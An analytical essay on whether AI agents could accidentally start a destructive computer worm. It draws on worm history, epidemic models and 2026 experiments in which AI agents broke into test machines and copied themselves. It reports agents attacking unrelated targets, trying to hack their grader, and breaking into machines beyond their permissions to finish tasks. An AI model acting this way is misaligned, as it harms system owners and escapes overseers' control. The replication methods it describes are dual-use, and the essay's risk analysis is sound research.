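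People take precautions according to how much trouble they expect. A team that would probably isolate a worm it knew was dangerous might put it on an ordinary server if it thought the worm was weak. Testing can encourage this mistake by hiding what a system could do outside the test environment. The developers in *Agentic Mess* begin by running their agent in a closed environment, where it improves slowly because it has so little to work with. Nothing goes wrong, so they connect it to a network of other agents and better models, and its performance rises sharply.

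Researchers also have reasons to take risks. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of a scientist who goes ahead with a dangerous experiment because success would bring fame. Each scientist may take only a small risk, but nobody adds up the risks they all take.

Even so, most prototypes would probably spread poorly in the outside world. Experimenters often stock a test network with old software and known flaws to give the worm something to find, and a worm that does well there may fail to spread on up-to-date computers. For academic prototypes, the weakest premise is therefore that the worm would work outside the test network. That premise is more likely to hold for a prototype that a military or an intelligence agency has built, because it has to work on real targets. If such a weapon escaped before anyone had decided to use it, the escape would still be an accident.

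### Instructions with no author

On 6 May 2010, stock-trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes, though none of the companies had written a program to do this. People later reversed the damage. Critch and Russell use this "flash crash" to illustrate a type of harm for which nobody in particular is mainly responsible.

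Something similar could happen among agents that leave notes for one another. For example, an agent might fix a fault on a server and write, "Make sure every machine you look after has this fix." A second agent applies the fix and copies the note into the instructions for the agents it supervises. A person keeps deleting the note, and a third agent, noticing that it keeps disappearing, adds a line telling other agents to put it back. Each addition is sensible on its own, but after a few weeks the company has an instruction that spreads and is hard to delete, though no person or agent set out to write one. The instruction is something like a virus in the narrow sense, because it is a piece of text that copies itself using the agents as hosts.

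Whether the note keeps spreading depends on how many of the agents that see it adopt it. Suppose each agent that adopts it shows it to three others. If one in four of those adopts it, each round of new adopters is three-quarters the size of the one before, and about four agents adopt the note in total before it dies out. If half of them adopt it, each round is one and a half times as large as the one before, and the tenth adds about 58 agents.

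Notes also change as agents summarise them, and a garbled note may stop making sense. But the weakest premise seems to be that a spreading note would do much damage. It only adds clutter until it makes agents do something destructive. The agents would also need control of a great many machines, and they could only use the access that people had given them or that they could get for themselves.

### Amodei's botnet

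Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the best-known recent warning of this kind in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September 2026, in which he argued that the AI industry should slow down. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, connects the warning to an incident that summer, when a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

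The passages in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* give most of Amodei's reasoning:

- The OpenAI agents behaved like "a fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them.
- A swarm with greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage even if it was no more misaligned than this one.
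- Similar but milder incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI.
- AI capabilities are improving at an accelerating rate. In six to twelve months, a swarm like this could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, which might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei also assumes that safeguards won't improve as fast as capabilities, which is why he wants the industry to slow down. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026). The botnet is an example of what he worries such a swarm could do, but he doesn't say that one will.

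Several security experts were unconvinced. Sabin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Amodei gave few details of how the takeover would happen. The OpenAI agents were taking part in a hacking test with their safety classifiers turned off. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained about people who don't show how they get from the concept to reality. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, partly because it has so many different networks and technologies.

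Dhamani is probably right about the entire internet, but a catastrophe doesn't require all of it. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, told Sabin that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, because they would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers. Damage of $10 billion would be a small fraction of what Amodei fears but would still meet the threshold for a catastrophe.

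Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, made a more specific objection. A traditional botnet costs its owner very little to run, but a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power, which Lee called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The provider of a commercial model can watch the swarm and cut it off, and if the swarm uses a freely available model instead, somebody has to pay for the computing.

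Cutting off access to an AI model would help against a botnet in which every machine depends on that model. It would help less against agents that ran on stolen computing power, although few hijacked machines could run a large model. It wouldn't stop a worm with fixed code that the agents had already written and released, because the worm would no longer need a model.

A bigger gap in Amodei's argument is the swarm's motive. Instrumental goals partly explain it, since a botnet provides more machines, and a persistent botnet keeps working when defenders disconnect some of them. But on Amodei's own account, the OpenAI agents were trying to get at their grader. It isn't clear why a swarm trying to get a good grade would need the whole internet, and it might well stop after seizing a few useful servers. To go further, it would need an open-ended task or would have to spread by mistake.

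### Would common sense prevent it?

Davis thought that an AI with anything like human intelligence would need common sense. It would therefore see no point in turning the world into paperclips or committing mass murder to fetch the milk, two standard examples from the debate. He thought an AI would only need to understand the problems of ethics well enough to avoid doing "spectacularly foolish and evil things", so nobody would have to solve them first. Spreading a worm across other people's computers to install an office update would surely count as foolish.

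In 2019 Davis thought that computers still lacked basic common sense and would take decades to acquire it. Current language models have at least some of the relevant knowledge. If someone asks a model whether it may break into a supplier's computers to finish an update by Monday, it will almost certainly answer no and explain why.

An AI system can know that an act is unwanted and still do it. Training makes an agent more likely to do whatever has earned it high scores, and the scoring may overlook how it got its results. Suppose an agent has to install an update on four hundred computers, some of them locked, and the test checks only whether every computer has the update. An agent that breaks into the locked ones gets full marks. An agent that stops to ask for the passwords gets full marks only if someone replies in time. Enough tests like that will make the agent more likely to break in,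 even if it could still explain why it shouldn't. Developers also train models to respect limits, but it is hard to tell in advance which training will have more influence in an unfamiliar situation.

In *AI #178*, the blogger thezvi interprets the Hugging Face attack as a case of models being so driven to complete their tasks that they use methods they know the user wouldn't want and has even tried to block. However, it is difficult to establish what a model knew when it acted.

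Davis also said that designers could build moral rules into their machines. This claim is about how a system is disposed to act, and it needs its own evidence, because designers might give a system common sense and still fail to make it behave well. Common sense would also help much more in some of the five cases than in others.

| Case | What goes wrong | Would common sense help? |
|---|---|---|
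| Agent seizes more machines | It puts the task ahead of other people's property | Yes, if the agent acts on it |
| Real network looks like a test | It has a false belief about where it is | Somewhat, since a careful agent would check first |
| Copying limit fails | Nobody has noticed a bug | Before release, perhaps, but a fixed program has no sense to use |
| Prototype escapes | Researchers misjudge what they have built | The researchers need it more than the prototype does |
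| Agents pass on an instruction | Many reasonable steps add up to a bad result | Not much, unless some agent sees the whole sequence |

Davis said he would worry more if certain types of AI system turned out to be inherently drawn to the single-minded pursuit of malevolence or of their own purposes. He thought this wildly unlikely, but accepted that it was an empirical question. But an agent that breaks into a computer to finish a user's update is not malevolent and is pursuing the user's purpose, so anyone looking only for the evidence Davis described would miss it.

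## What does self-spreading code need to become a catastrophe?

To spread by itself, a program must find other computers, get into them, copy itself there and run. To become a catastrophe, it must also do serious damage and survive people's attempts to remove it. Slammer, a worm that hit the internet in January 2003, did most of this with 376 bytes of code, about the length of a short paragraph, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003).

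| Requirement | Slammer | The office agent's update program |
|---|---|---|
| A way in | A flaw in Microsoft's database software | Passwords from the company, or a flaw in remote-management software |
| Running there | The flaw made the computer run the worm | The same access lets the program start |
| Finding more machines | It tried addresses at random | It looks for neighbours that lack the update |
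| Copying | It sent itself whole in a single message | It copies itself to each machine it enters |
| Surviving | A restart cleared it, but another copy could soon reinfect the machine | It stays on the disk, though a machine that can't start can't spread it |
| Doing damage | It flooded networks | It removes a component that strangers' computers need |

Failing at one of these can be enough to stop a worm. The first version of Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, had a bug that made every copy work through the same addresses. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) explains that this version never infected many machines. Six days later a nearly identical program appeared with the bug fixed, and it infected more than 359,000 machines in a day. An agent's program could easily contain a similar bug, because nobody would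 have tested it on the wider internet.

A worm can also survive by luck. Code Red's author programmed it to stop spreading at midnight, but some infected computers had the wrong time. The worm survived on those computers until 1 August, when its schedule allowed it to spread again, and it caused a second outbreak. A company's self-copying tool could outlast its stop date for the same reason.

The number of machines a worm infects is a poor guide to the damage it does. NotPetya infected about 670,000 systems, far fewer than ILOVEYOU, yet Halstead and Righetti think it may have been the most expensive worm attack ever. It encrypted people's files, and because it ran with the highest level of access, it could also scramble the records a computer needs to start up and find files on its disk.

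### Why getting in is the hard part

Halstead and Righetti argue that elite exploits are the main bottleneck for worms that destroy data. They think developing such an exploit is substantially harder than all the other work on the worm combined. Each part of their definition removes an obstacle to spreading or doing damage. If the exploit needs no action by the victim, the worm can spread without anyone clicking on something, and defenders can't stop it by warning people not to click. Running code remotely turns each new victim into another source of infection. Administrator rights give the worm access to backups and help it move through the local network. An exploit for widely used software has plenty of targets.

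Halstead and Righetti's main evidence is what happened in 2017. Analysts at America's National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly took nearly a year to develop an exploit called EternalBlue. The agency used it in secret for at least five years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it and published it on 14 April 2017. The WannaCry worm used EternalBlue 28 days later, and NotPetya used it with another of the leaked exploits after 74 days (their summary says two months). A third worm, EternalRocks, appeared about a month after the leak and used seven of the NSA's tools. It had no destructive payload, and its developer shut it down after the press noticed it. Their list of 17 includes no worm between Conficker, in 2008, and the leak.

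Prices also suggest that elite exploits are much harder to make than payloads. A payload that wipes or encrypts files sells for about $1,000, while brokers who supply governments pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit. If ordinary hackers could make elite exploits, the supply would grow and the price would collapse. The price of an exploit overstates the cost of the work, since it also reflects how much a spy agency wants the result. But Halstead and Righetti roughly estimate that EternalBlue cost $100,000 to $1 million to develop, which is still at least a hundred times the price of the payload.

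The evidence from 2017 has some gaps. Russian hackers began working on NotPetya in December 2016, and they may have had the NSA's exploits by February, before the public leak. Halstead and Righetti aren't sure whether Russia and North Korea lacked elite exploits of their own or were saving them for spying. Either way, elite exploits would be scarce. But after the leak anyone could download EternalBlue, and no lone hacker produced anything like WannaCry before most people had installed the patch. Even the North Korean team made several errors in its code. So the work besides finding exploits must be fairly hard too, at least for people.

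NotPetya also didn't depend entirely on its exploits. It entered companies through accounting software that 80 per cent of Ukrainian firms used. Once inside, it collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, including machines that had Microsoft's patch installed.

Halstead and Righetti themselves doubt that elite exploits are strictly necessary. Their reviewers suggested that a worm could combine many weaker exploits, infect people who visit a popular website, or use AI to rewrite itself as it meets new defences. Of the 17 major worms in Halstead and Righetti's table, only five used an elite exploit: Nimda, Sasser, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya. However, the most recent major worm without one was Storm Worm in 2007.

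A destructive worm needs powerful access to a very large number of machines. An outsider usually needs an elite exploit to get that access, but an AI agent may already have some of it. If a software company lets an agent send updates to ten million customers, a mistake in one of those updates could reach all ten million without any exploit. The office agent's passwords cover only four hundred computers. To spread widely, a program with that access would need an elite exploit almost as much as a criminal's program would.

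### Why individuals stopped releasing large worms

Of the 17 worms, 13 date from 1999 to 2004, and individuals probably wrote many of those. Only four came later, from criminal groups or states. Despite the list's weaknesses, Halstead and Righetti conclude that the decline is real, because independent evidence shows that worms became harder to write.

Ten of the 13 early worms spread by email. They typically arrived as an attachment, and when someone opened it, they sent themselves to everyone in that person's address book. In 2003 Microsoft introduced a filter that soon caught more than 90 per cent of spam, and Google now claims to catch more than 99.9 per cent. Suppose three of each victim's contacts would open the attachment. If a filter stops nine copies in ten, each victim infects 0.3 others on average, and the outbreak dies out.

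The other three early worms, Code Red, Slammer and Sasser, attacked software flaws directly, and Nimda used both methods. Microsoft began issuing patches on a regular schedule in 2003 because of worms like these, and in 2004 an update to Windows XP turned on a firewall by default. Later systems put programs in compartments with limited access, so a flaw in one program no longer gives an attacker the whole computer. EternalBlue took control of a machine with a single exploit, but doing the same today would probably take a chain of three or four. Calleja and colleagues, whose study Halstead and Righetti cite, estimate that the average piece of malicious software took one person about one month to write in 2000 and about ten months in 2018.

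A change in motives explains part of the decline. Worms attract police attention, and criminals have found that they can make more money by choosing their victims. North Korea collected only about $250,000 from WannaCry but stole $81 million in a single attack on Bangladesh's central bank. Profit and fear of the police don't explain why people who wrote worms to show off or cause chaos have stopped too. With so many amateur hackers, some would surely still release a destructive worm if they could.

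Elite exploits may be getting less rare. Halstead and Righetti counted those that attackers used before the software's maker knew of the flaw. They found about four from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. This finding is tentative, because they used an AI model to sort the cases and nobody else has checked the result.

### How an outbreak grows

Staniford and colleagues modelled Code Red with an equation that biologists use for epidemics. Let *i* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and let *b* be the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per hour if no others had the worm yet. As the worm spreads, more of the vulnerable machines it finds already have it. Only a share 1 − *i* of them are new, so each infected machine infects *b*(1 − *i*) others per hour. The infected share therefore grows at the rate

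d*i*/d*t* = *b*·*i*(1 − *i*).

At first *i* is close to zero, and the number of infected machines doubles every (ln 2)/*b* hours, or about 0.69/*b*. Growth slows as the worm runs out of new machines to infect. The equation assumes that the worm picks its targets at random, that it can reach every vulnerable machine equally easily, and that nobody repairs anything during the outbreak. Even so, it fits Code Red's first day well, with a *b* of about 1.8 per hour.

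To include repairs, suppose people clean or disconnect infected machines at a rate *d*, so that a machine stays infected for 1/*d* hours on average. Then

d*i*/d*t* = *b*·*i*(1 − *i*) − *d*·*i* = *i*·[*b*(1 − *i*) − *d*].

The outbreak grows only while the part in square brackets is positive. That part is largest at the start, when *i* is almost zero and the brackets equal almost exactly *b* − *d*. If *b* is greater than *d*, the outbreak grows. Otherwise, the infected share can only shrink. Each infected machine infects *b*/*d* others before somebody cleans it, so the outbreak takes off if that number is above one.

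The later course of the outbreak depends on how people repair their machines. If they only restart them and leave the flaw open, the worm can return, and the infected share of vulnerable machines settles at 1 − *d*/*b*. With a *b* of 2 and a *d* of 0.5, that share is three-quarters. If people also install a patch, the worm can't reinfect the patched machines, and the outbreak eventually ends.

A worm stops growing when *d* reaches *b*, so the faster it spreads at first, the faster defenders would have to clean each machine to halt its growth.

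| Outbreak | Early speed | Average cleaning time that would stop growth |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer, January 2003 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Code Red, July 2001 | 1.8 new infections per machine per hour | 33 minutes |
| Code Red, August 2001 | 0.7 new infections per machine per hour | 86 minutes |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Doubled every 1.2 hours | 1 hour 44 minutes |

An accidental worm could be much slower than any of these. If each copy of the office program looked for new machines once a night and got into one, people could stop its growth by cleaning each infected machine within a day on average, but they would first have to recognise that it was spreading.

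### Slammer

Slammer exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. It spread fast because it didn't have to wait for replies. Code Red had to contact each address and wait for an answer before sending itself, but a machine infected with Slammer could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed.

Moore and colleagues recorded about 75,000 infected machines and estimated that the number doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, in the first minute. Suppose that 75,000 machines were vulnerable and the worm began on one of them. In the model without repairs, the ratio of infected to uninfected machines, *i*/(1 − *i*), doubles every 8.5 seconds throughout the outbreak. It starts at 1 to 74,999 and reaches 1 to 1 when half the machines are infected. That takes log₂(74,999) ≈ 16.2 doublings, or about 138 seconds (2.3 minutes). Reaching 90 per cent takes another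 27 seconds.

Moore and colleagues couldn't detect every infected machine, so their figure of 75,000 is a minimum. A rough check suggests the true number was higher. Each copy tried about 4,000 addresses per second out of roughly 4.3 billion. If 75,000 of those 4.3 billion addresses had belonged to vulnerable machines, each copy would have found about four a minute. Moore and colleagues put the early rate at about seven, which would fit a total of about 125,000. The total has little effect on the timing, though, because twice as many machines would delay the halfway point only by the time the number of infections took to double once.

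The doubling time is less certain. Moore and colleagues equate seven new infections per minute with doubling every 8.5 seconds, but in the equation a *b* of seven per minute means doubling every 5.9 seconds. They may have used the time that one copy took to infect one more machine, which is 60/7 ≈ 8.6 seconds. That equals the doubling time only if new copies wait that long before they start spreading. With the faster rate, the model reaches the halfway point in 1.6 minutes instead of 2.3, and both are too short for anyone to have organised a defence.

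The real outbreak followed the model closely at first, then abruptly levelled off because Slammer had filled up the networks it was using, some of which failed under the load. At their early pace, 75,000 copies of the worm would have tried 300 million addresses per second, but the measured rate peaked at 55 million after about three minutes. In the model, the worm infects 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines in under three minutes. Moore and colleagues can say only that the real worm did so within ten minutes.

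Within an hour, many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic. This relieved the networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. The operators were lucky that Slammer used a channel little else depended on. If it had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm.

### What an accident would lack, and what it wouldn't need

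All of Slammer's harm came from the traffic it generated by copying itself. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines stopped working, and the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, lost its data-entry terminals. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) attributes most of the disruption to infected machines that used up their own site's internet connection and cut off every other computer there. At other sites, equipment crashed under the traffic. An accidental worm could do the same if, as with Morris's worm, nobody had limited how often it tried to copy itself.

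But this kind of harm mostly ends when people restart or disconnect the machines, so load alone is unlikely to cause $10 billion in damage. Nicholas Weaver, a member of the team, told SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version of Slammer could have erased the hard drives of the machines it infected. An accidental worm could do that only as a side effect. Maintenance tools are the most likely to have such side effects, because they run with administrator rights and change files that a computer needs to work. A program that got out of control while collecting facts about physics would not need to change those files.

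An attacker also chooses an exploit that works on a great many machines, whereas an agent trying to finish a task uses whatever opens the machine it needs. Even so, that will often be a flaw in popular software. If 90 of the office's 100 locked computers run the same remote-management program and the other ten run ten different ones, the agent will probably encounter the popular one first. But popular software gets more testing, and if the flaw is old, most other companies will have patched it.

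Accidental code also wouldn't be designed to avoid detection. Modern security software monitors for suspicious behaviour, such as one computer contacting large numbers of others, and would be most effective against code that doesn't evade it. Halstead and Righetti think such monitoring might stop even a worm that uses an unknown flaw. But legitimate maintenance programs also contact large numbers of computers, and administrators often set their security software to allow them. The office program might be covered by such an exception inside the company, though probably not at the supplier.

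Attackers can delay a worm's damage until it has spread widely. The office update delays its damage by accident, because computers that need the missing component fail only when someone restarts them. Suppose the number of machines it has reached doubles every day, and people restart their computers about once a week, at random times. Then at any point in the outbreak, only about one in six of those machines will have failed. Each failure stops one copy from spreading, so it counts towards *d* in the equation. An update that broke machines immediately would do much less harm overall, because its copies would stop working before they could spread.

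### What slows a worm down

Patching before an outbreak reduces the number of vulnerable machines. If a worm tries addresses at random, this also reduces *b*, because fewer of its attempts succeed. When Code Red returned less than two weeks after its first outbreak, *b* had fallen from 1.8 to about 0.7 per hour, but the worm still caused another large outbreak. The code hadn't changed, so Staniford and colleagues infer that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to a little under 40 per cent of its earlier level.

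If a share *p* of the machines have the patch, the worm's rate falls to *b*(1 − *p*), and it can't grow once *p* is above 1 − *d*/*b*. If people take two hours on average to clean an infected machine, *d* is 0.5 per hour, and stopping Code Red would have required patches on 72 per cent of the machines. Slammer would have required 99.8 per cent. Partial patching is still worthwhile against a worm that fast, because it can't infect the patched machines.

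Patching during an outbreak is usually too slow to make much difference. In 2021, when attackers were exploiting serious flaws in Microsoft's email server software, owners had patched about 80 per cent of the servers after 10 days and more than 92 per cent after 23 days. That was probably faster than usual, because people knew about the attacks. But WannaCry did most of its damage in seven hours. If only the worm's maker knows about the flaw, there is no patch to install when the outbreak starts.

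Keeping networks separate limits how many machines a single outbreak can reach. If a million vulnerable machines are divided equally among 1,000 sealed networks, a worm that gets into one network can infect only 1,000 machines. But a single connection between two networks can let a worm cross. The shipping company Maersk had the infected accounting software on one computer in Ukraine, and from there NotPetya spread through the company's worldwide network. It almost wiped out all of Maersk's data. One backup of an essential server survived because a power cut in Ghana had taken it offline. Separation would also do little to stop the office program from reaching the supplier, because the two companies had connected their networks on purpose.

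When people use different software, fewer machines share any one flaw. WannaCry worked on Windows 8 and earlier versions, and Microsoft said it knew of no infections on Windows 10. About 400 million of the world's roughly 2 billion computers ran those versions. If a worm picks addresses at random, this variety reduces both the number of vulnerable machines and *b*, as patching does.

Rare software isn't safe from a fast worm, however. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm like Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 machines in under an hour, although people had thought such small groups were hard for worms to find. Software variety also helps less when companies with otherwise different systems all install the same product, as CrowdStrike's customers had done.

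These measures don't help people clean machines faster. Moore and colleagues concluded in 2003 that defences against fast worms would have to be automatic, and today's security software can disconnect a suspicious machine within seconds. To be that fast, it has to act before a person can check whether the traffic is legitimate. Companies may be reluctant to let it act against their own maintenance tools without that check, but those tools are the programs most likely to start an accidental outbreak.

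## Which of those steps can AI systems now carry out?

In laboratory tests, AI systems have found vulnerable computers, broken into them, and started copies of themselves there, which then did the same to other computers. But in each test someone had told the system to spread, and the computers were easy targets. The results are good evidence that AI systems can do this, but we can't infer much from them about how often one would do it unasked.

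*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete test, the one that Scientific American reported on. The worm in this test uses an AI model to decide what to do. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it, and it fits on a single high-end graphics chip of the kind that data centres use for AI. The researchers released the worm from one computer into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, which imitated a company's servers, office computers and smart devices. Its task was to take over as many machines as possible without human help.

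The experiment ran 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network.

A real network would have been much harder for the worm to spread through. The researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine, so the worm never had to search for weak machines among well-protected ones. Every machine could also reach every other, and no antivirus program or other active defence was running.

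### Getting in

WannaCry relied on one flaw in Windows, so patching that flaw was enough to keep it out. Guan and colleagues' worm examines each machine, finds its weaknesses and writes an attack to exploit them. Some of the flaws planted in the machines were famous, including the one that EternalBlue exploits, but many were everyday weaknesses such as default passwords and badly configured software. This supports the suggestion from Halstead and Righetti's reviewers that a worm could combine many weaker exploits instead of relying on an elite one. It is still unknown how far such a worm would spread where most machines have no obvious weakness.

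The worm was also clumsy. It identified the right flaw in 82 per cent of its attempts but gained administrator rights in only 44 per cent. In two-thirds of the failed break-ins, it had chosen a suitable attack and then made a mistake in the code. Persistence made up for much of this, because one copy could try again where another had failed. If every attempt had an independent 44 per cent chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed with a probability of

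1 − 0.56³ ≈ 82 per cent.

The real attempts weren't independent, since some machines were much harder targets than others. On average, about ten of the 33 machines withstood every attempt during the week.

The researchers also tested the worm on three flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could read published information about the flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Two of the three flaws only give more rights to someone who is already on the machine, so they wouldn't have let the worm in by themselves. But owners often take weeks to install a patch, so a worm that can use a flaw within days of its publication will find many machines unpatched. An agent trying to get past a locked office computer could look up a new flaw in the same way.

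AI agents can also break into networks that nobody has made easy to attack. Guan and colleagues cite a test by Lin and colleagues in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional penetration testers (people organisations pay to look for ways in) on a large organisation's live network. Guan and colleagues also cite a test in which an agent succeeded on 37 of 40 simulated networks. Both agents used large commercial models, and neither copied itself.

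In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had misused Claude to break into real organisations and spy on them. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at only four to six points per campaign.

None of these attacks required the AI to discover a previously unknown flaw, the usual starting point for an elite exploit. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe software flaws. According to Tom's Hardware, critics later questioned how much of this claim rested on a small sample that people had checked by hand.

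Even if the claim is right, most severe flaws won't lead to an elite exploit. But if one in 1,000 did (an invented figure), 5,000 flaws would yield five elite exploits, about as many as Halstead and Righetti found attackers using in all of 2025 before the software's makers knew about them. Anthropic's model was looking for flaws because people had asked it to, and they could report what it found. An accident would require an agent to find such a flaw while doing some other job and then use it.

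### Copying itself and starting up

Once a worm is inside a machine, it has to transfer its files, install any other software they need and start running. Slammer did all this in one message, but an AI agent is a much bigger and more delicate program. Guan and colleagues' model kept making mistakes at this stage, so the researchers gave it ready-made tools for packing up the worm and launching a copy. With those tools, it succeeded on 88 per cent of the machines it had broken into, a figure that partly reflects how good the tools were.

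In the seven-day runs, the worm copied the program that surrounds the model but not the model itself, which ran on the researchers' own chips. In separate tests on machines with suitable chips, the worm set up both a working model and a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. Copies on weaker machines can then send their requests to the infected machines that have a model.

This weakens Rob Lee's argument that a swarm of AI agents can be controlled because somebody has to provide its computing power. A worm like this one can steal computing power, so it has no provider to cut it off. But it needs to find machines with the right chips. Five of the 33 machines in the test network represented such computers, which is probably a far higher share than in an ordinary office.

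Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether one agent could do the whole job (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). The researchers told each agent to break into a server through a web application with a single, fairly easy flaw, and then install a working copy of an AI model there. The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so they copied Qwen's.

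| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

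Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one chip, did as well as GPT-5.4 when neither refused. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's rate drops to 15 per cent and the larger Qwen model's rate drops to 7 per cent.

Refusals matter a great deal for misuse but perhaps less for accidents. A model that refuses an order to hack a server and copy itself has recognised the order as harmful. In an accident nobody gives that order, so the model would have to recognise the harm in a step it thought of itself. Air and colleagues measured only whether a model can replicate, which they distinguish from whether it tends to.

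Breaking into the server was often easier than finding the model's files. The larger Qwen model gained full control of the server in 64 per cent of the runs in which it didn't refuse. It then handed over to a second agent, which was supposed to copy the model but found the model's files in only 26 per cent of the runs.

A worm's copies must also be able to copy themselves. When Air and colleagues started from a server that an agent had already set up, the larger Qwen model succeeded against a second target in 9 per cent of runs and against a third in 6 per cent. At 9 per cent, a copy would have to attack about 11 similar servers on average to produce one new copy. An outbreak could grow despite a low success rate if each copy found enough weak servers before somebody removed it.

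In the most striking run, the researchers gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a computer in Canada. Over 2 hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, using a different flaw each time and without human intervention. However, the researchers had prepared the machines, each with a suitable chip, and made sure that every copy could find the next target. One success is also not enough to estimate how often such a chain would succeed.

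Earlier tests did not require AI systems to break in. In a 2025 study cited by Air and colleagues, Pan and colleagues found that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves when asked. One open-weight model succeeded in 70 per cent of trials, but it had direct access to the copy's destination.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides replication into separate tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes examples such as opening a cloud computing account, copying a model's weights off a protected server, and creating copies that can create further copies. Success rates on these tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. In its December 2025 report, AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions,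 partly because they had trouble gaining access to new computers and keeping it. Air and colleagues' results, five months later, suggest that gaining access has become easier, at least on weak targets. The researchers didn't test whether a copy could survive an administrator's attempts to remove it.

A worm can also spread between AI systems without copying a model or breaking into anything. Guan and colleagues cite Cohen and colleagues, who wrote a message that made AI email assistants include it in the messages they sent, so that it passed from one assistant to the next. This message resembles the maintenance note that agents kept passing on, except that it was designed to spread. Agents would need some other reason to copy an accidental note.

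### How fast would such a worm spread?

Guan and colleagues' worm spread from one machine to about 20 in a week. That is log₂(20) ≈ 4.3 doublings, or one every 1.6 days. This makes *b*, in the equation that fitted Code Red, about 0.69/1.6 ≈ 0.43 new infections per infected machine per day. Growth would stop if people cleaned each infected machine within 1/0.43 ≈ 2.3 days on average. For WannaCry, they would have had to do so within 1 hour 44 minutes.

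The equation fits this worm only roughly. In the equation, each new copy speeds up the outbreak at first, but the number of infected machines rose at a fairly steady rate and then levelled off as the easy targets ran out. With a doubling every 1.6 days, the worm would have been on eight or nine machines after five days, but it was on about half the network. Fitting the equation to the day-five count instead gives a doubling time of 1.2 days and a cleaning time of 1.8 days, so the cleaning time can't be stated more precisely than "about two days".

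The test conditions also affected the worm's speed. Planted flaws and a lack of defences made it faster than it would be on a real network. The researchers' supply of chips also sped it up, because no copy had to wait for the worm to capture a machine that could run a model. But the network had only 33 machines, so the worm soon began to run out of targets.

The worm was slow because it had to query its model hundreds of times for each target. Guan and colleagues expect these queries to take less time as chips and models improve. For now, a company that noticed the outbreak could probably clean a machine within two days.

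A patch keeps out a worm that depends on one flaw, but an adaptive worm may reinfect a cleaned machine through another weakness. In the equation, this is like restarting the machines without patching them, so the infected share of vulnerable machines settles at 1 − *d*/*b*. If people took five days on average to clean a machine, *d* would be 0.2 per day, and the share would settle at 1 − 0.2/0.43, or just over half. To end the outbreak, they would have to clean machines faster or fix most of the weaknesses the worm could find.

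### Could household devices run one?

Most computers don't have the chips that large models need, so *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) looks at cheap internet-connected devices. Anthropic based its warning about smart ovens and TV boxes on this research, though Zhou and Freeman think the number of copies on such devices might take days to double.

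The researchers tested several of the necessary abilities separately. In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had to get another small model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. In another, the researchers bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each and divided a model with 26 billion parameters among them. Together, the boxes ran it at only 0.39 tokens per second, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. A token is a word or part of one, so the boxes needed several minutes to produce a paragraph.

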